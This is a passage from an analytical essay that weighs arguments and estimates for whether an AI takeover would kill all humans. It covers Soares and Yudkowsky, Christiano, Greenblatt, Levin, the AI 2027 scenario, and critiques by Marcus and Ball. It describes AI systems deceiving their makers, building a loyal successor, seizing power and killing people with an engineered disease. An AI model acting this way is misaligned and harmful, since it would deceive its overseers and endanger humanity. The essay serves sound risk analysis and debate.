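3. The AI will therefore use the Earth's resources for its own projects, and people will be unable to stop it.
4. People need those same resources, such as a stable climate and sunlight, and will die without them.

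Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". This doesn't require the AI to hate anyone, just as builders can pour a foundation over an ants' nest without having anything against the ants.

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent AI would use the Earth's energy as well as the far larger supply in space. It would take anything that yielded more energy than was needed to collect it, including living things, so the energy in space would not lead it to leave people alone. He adds that an AI might also kill people on purpose, because people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and removing them may be easier than guarding against that forever.

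Soares also answers the objection that people haven't wiped out cows. Horse numbers fell sharply after the car arrived, and most of the horses that remain are kept because people like them. An AI that liked people in the same way would keep them too, but he says no one knows how to build one.

The side-effect argument exposes a gap in RAND's reasoning about the climate. The team thought damage on that scale had to be deliberate because it would require hiding the work from human observers. An AI that already ran the world's industry would not need to hide, and could make the planet uninhabitable by building without regard for the heat. But RAND's other conditions would still apply. The AI would need enough robots to mine, build and repair everything without people, because until then, killing people would destroy its own workforce.

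Yudkowsky and Soares are very confident that everyone would die, though less absolute than the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the book's website. A doctor might conceivably save the friend, they argue, but no one would add that to the warning.

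### The cost of sparing people

Well before his September 2026 warning, Christiano replied at length to Soares's essay. He thought an AI takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but he put it at "more like a 50% than a 99% chance".

His main argument is that a superintelligence would give up very little by letting people live. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month, and he guessed that killing people would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually reach. A trillionth of what humanity has to spend is about $100 a year, and people readily spend more than that on wild animals they will never see. An AI that cared about human survival even that slightly would have more reason to let people live than to take the extra resources.

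So step 1 has to be stronger than it looks. The AI must hardly care about people at all, or care about them in a way that does them no good. It isn't enough for it to care far more about other things.

Soares accepted that his essay covered only a completely indifferent AI. He thinks that making an AI care a little is almost as hard as aligning it fully, and that even this might not save anyone. An AI with some fondness for human-like things might replace people with a version it liked better. On their website, he and Yudkowsky answer the question *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* with "Not in the way that matters". For example, an AI trained to produce satisfied customers might end up valuing signs of satisfaction, and there are probably easier ways to get those than keeping eight billion people happy.

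A contributor to the discussion *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly ‘nice’?* objects that people do care slightly about what actual cows want, and don't kill them for trivial gains. That is true, but people still slaughter hundreds of millions of cattle a year because they gain something by it, so slight care protects the weak only when killing them brings almost no benefit.

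This is why Christiano expected most of the danger to come from other causes. If several powerful AIs were fighting each other, one that stopped to protect people might lose to one that didn't, even though the delay would hardly matter in peacetime. A fairly weak AI might kill people because it had no safer way to win. An AI might also be impatient or want the Earth in particular.

Greenblatt builds his 25% from similar parts. He gives a 15% chance that industrial expansion kills everyone, about 4% that the AI actively wants people dead, and about 5% that the killing happens as part of the takeover. The first figure depends heavily on his guess that an AI would be 85% likely to have at least a small motive to keep people alive. One reader who liked his reasoning put that likelihood at no more than 10–15%, which would raise the share of takeovers in which no small motive protects people from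 about 30% to about 90%. Nobody has evidence about a superintelligence's motives that could show which guess is closer.

Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, thinks Greenblatt's middle outcomes are unlikely. He argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, and the AI would then either lose or have a reason to finish them off. Defences also tend to hold until they suddenly fail, as when hospitals are overwhelmed in a pandemic. Levin compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He estimates that an AI takeover would kill about 89% of people on average.

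Levin's 89% depends partly on what counts as a takeover. He gives a 29% chance of extinction or something close to it, 8% that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and 63% that it kills fewer than 1%. Those numbers give 89% if only the first two groups count as takeovers and half of humanity dies in the second. This excludes a takeover that kills almost nobody, like the surrender after Rotterdam. The airliner comparison also leaves out the difficulty that RAND found, because humanity is spread out, unlike passengers on a plane. And Levin's 29% includes futures in which an AI keeps a few people alive as if in a zoo, so his chance of complete extinction must be lower.

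### The *AI 2027* scenario

All of these arguments are abstract. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) tried to tell the whole story month by month in *AI 2027*, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The scenario has two endings, including one in which everyone dies.

In that ending, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research, and its AI develops aims its makers did not intend. Researchers catch the AI lying, but with a Chinese rival close behind, the company continues. The AI then designs a successor loyal to it, which officials and generals adopt because its advice is superb.

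In the *AI 2027* scenario, people have probably lost any chance of controlling their future by the end of 2027, but they don't notice. Over the next two years, diseases disappear, poverty ends, and the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace that is really a bargain between the AIs. By 2030 the robots' factories have run out of space. The AI finds people "too much of an impediment", kills nearly all of them with an engineered disease and sends drones after the rest.

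In the story, the AI kills people deliberately, but only to clear land. The story also meets all four of RAND's conditions. People build the robots themselves, the AI persuades them to hand over power, and it waits until it no longer needs them. This is useful because RAND's team had found it hard to see how an AI could outlive its human maintainers, but it shows only that the four conditions can fit into one story, not that the story is likely. The authors call their task impossible and present the story as one of many possible futures.

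Christiano's argument about how little an AI would give up by sparing people applies here too. The AI in the story accepts years of delay to make sure of winning, and a footnote explains that expanding into space a few years later loses it only a tiny fraction of what it could reach. Another footnote says that it could take its materials from Mercury and the asteroids if it had a reason to preserve the Earth. Yet it kills everyone about three months after it starts building around them. The authors can explain this by saying that their AI doesn't care about people at all, but that is an assumption about its character that can't be tested within the story.

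In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the company slows down and builds an AI that obeys its leaders and some government officials. Humanity survives, but a small committee has power over its fate.

The authors said 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, with their median guesses somewhat later. A later update put superintelligence at 2034 and gave no date for humanity's destruction, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. In a further scenario, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two strong rivals only a month behind. Christiano considered a contest between AIs the most dangerous situation for the people caught between them.

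### Marcus: nobody has explained how

Marcus grants for the sake of argument that machines might become superintelligent and want to take over, and that no one could unplug them. He writes that someone would still have to explain how motive and superintelligence lead to the complete annihilation of the species. He has never seen anyone who warns of extinction do this "with nuance and sophistication". He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares made the best attempt, but he finds their book's account of the extinction itself weak and unconvincing. He also says that people who warn of extinction underrate humanity and know nothing about how war works, although they are in effect predicting a war between humans and machines.

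Marcus is right that Coxon and Hubinger described no route from loss of control to extinction. His question about motive has an answer, because the side-effect argument requires only that an AI be indifferent to people. *AI 2027* also partly answers his point about war, since in that scenario people have already handed over their armies and factories and there is no war for them to win. Marcus might reply that real governments would never hand these over, and nothing in the scenario proves him wrong.

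His demand for a convincing account of the final stage has no good answer yet. *AI 2027* says that guessing the strategy of a superhuman AI is like predicting the moves of a much better chess player. People often add that a beginner who can't name a grandmaster's moves can still be sure of losing. But losing at chess corresponds to losing control, and the comparison doesn't show that the winner would then kill everyone on the losing side. The beginner's loss is also predictable from long records of past games, and no one has ever watched a superintelligence compete with people for anything.

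Lawfare's review of the book reached a similar verdict to Marcus's, calling the central thesis unproven because Yudkowsky and Soares had not settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system.

Marcus has long made the same distinction between catastrophe and extinction. In 2023 he described how people might use AI to cause chaos, which a government might blame on Russia, leading to nuclear war. Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* quotes his conclusion: "Extinction? I don't know." He was less cautious in a September 2026 headline, where he stated without qualification that AI would not kill all humans by 2030.

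### Ball: the wrong question

In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball says the real counter-argument is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing", and he doesn't argue about how AI might kill everyone. He argues that the AI industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate. In his account, it draws on old stories about intelligent machines and a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and it presents technical progress as a law of nature. Journalists then assume that the people who make the technology must know best. Ball thinks the companies have come to believe the myth themselves, so he isn't quite accusing them of using the warnings as marketing.

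His point about expertise is good, and similar to Marcus's point about what lab staff know outside their own field. Experts in epidemics, agriculture and the climate would have more to contribute, but reporters rarely asked them in September.

But the source of a claim doesn't determine whether it is true. RAND is not an AI company, and Vermeer's team was sceptical. Yudkowsky and Soares work for a non-profit and want governments to stop the industry. They also reject the idea that superintelligence is inevitable, since they are appealing to people who could prevent it. Ball's criticism gives readers a reason to stop deferring to the labs, but they would then have to examine the argument itself.

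### No known route, or no route

Marcus can fairly say that nobody has described a convincing route from loss of control to the death of everyone, but that doesn't mean no such route exists.

The first justifies rejecting particular stories, and distrusting anyone who says extinction is nearly certain. It is also some evidence for the second, but how much depends on how likely researchers were to find a route if there was one. Suppose someone initially thinks there's a 50% chance that a workable route exists, and that researchers would by now have had a 40% chance of finding it. Their failure should reduce the 50% to 37.5%. If any route would be so hard for people to find, though not for a superintelligence, that researchers had just a 2% chance, the 50% should hardly move. People who found a convincing way to kill everyone would also have good reason not to publish it.

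The second claim would justify leaving extinction out of AI policy. Establishing it would require an argument that covers every method of causing extinction, including those nobody has thought of. RAND's team tried to establish a much more modest claim and could not.

Failing to rule extinction out doesn't make it 10% likely, either.

Vermeer concludes from the study that people should not shut down AI development, because that would mean giving up large benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He would rather reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases, watch more closely for pandemics and invest in AI safety research. Those measures make sense whether or not AI is the danger. But his team looked only at extinction. A takeover that killed half of humanity, or a permanent one that killed nobody, would have counted as survival, so the study's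 results can't show that a pause would be a mistake.

Greenblatt and Christiano both think the exact chance of extinction after a takeover should make little difference to what people do, since the other outcomes are bad enough. One commenter in the exchange between Christiano and Soares disagreed, at least about what to tell the public, arguing that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The commenter wrote that it would be deceptive for someone to claim that death is nearly certain to win support without believing it, much as it would be for climate activists to claim that missing the next emissions target will soon kill everyone.
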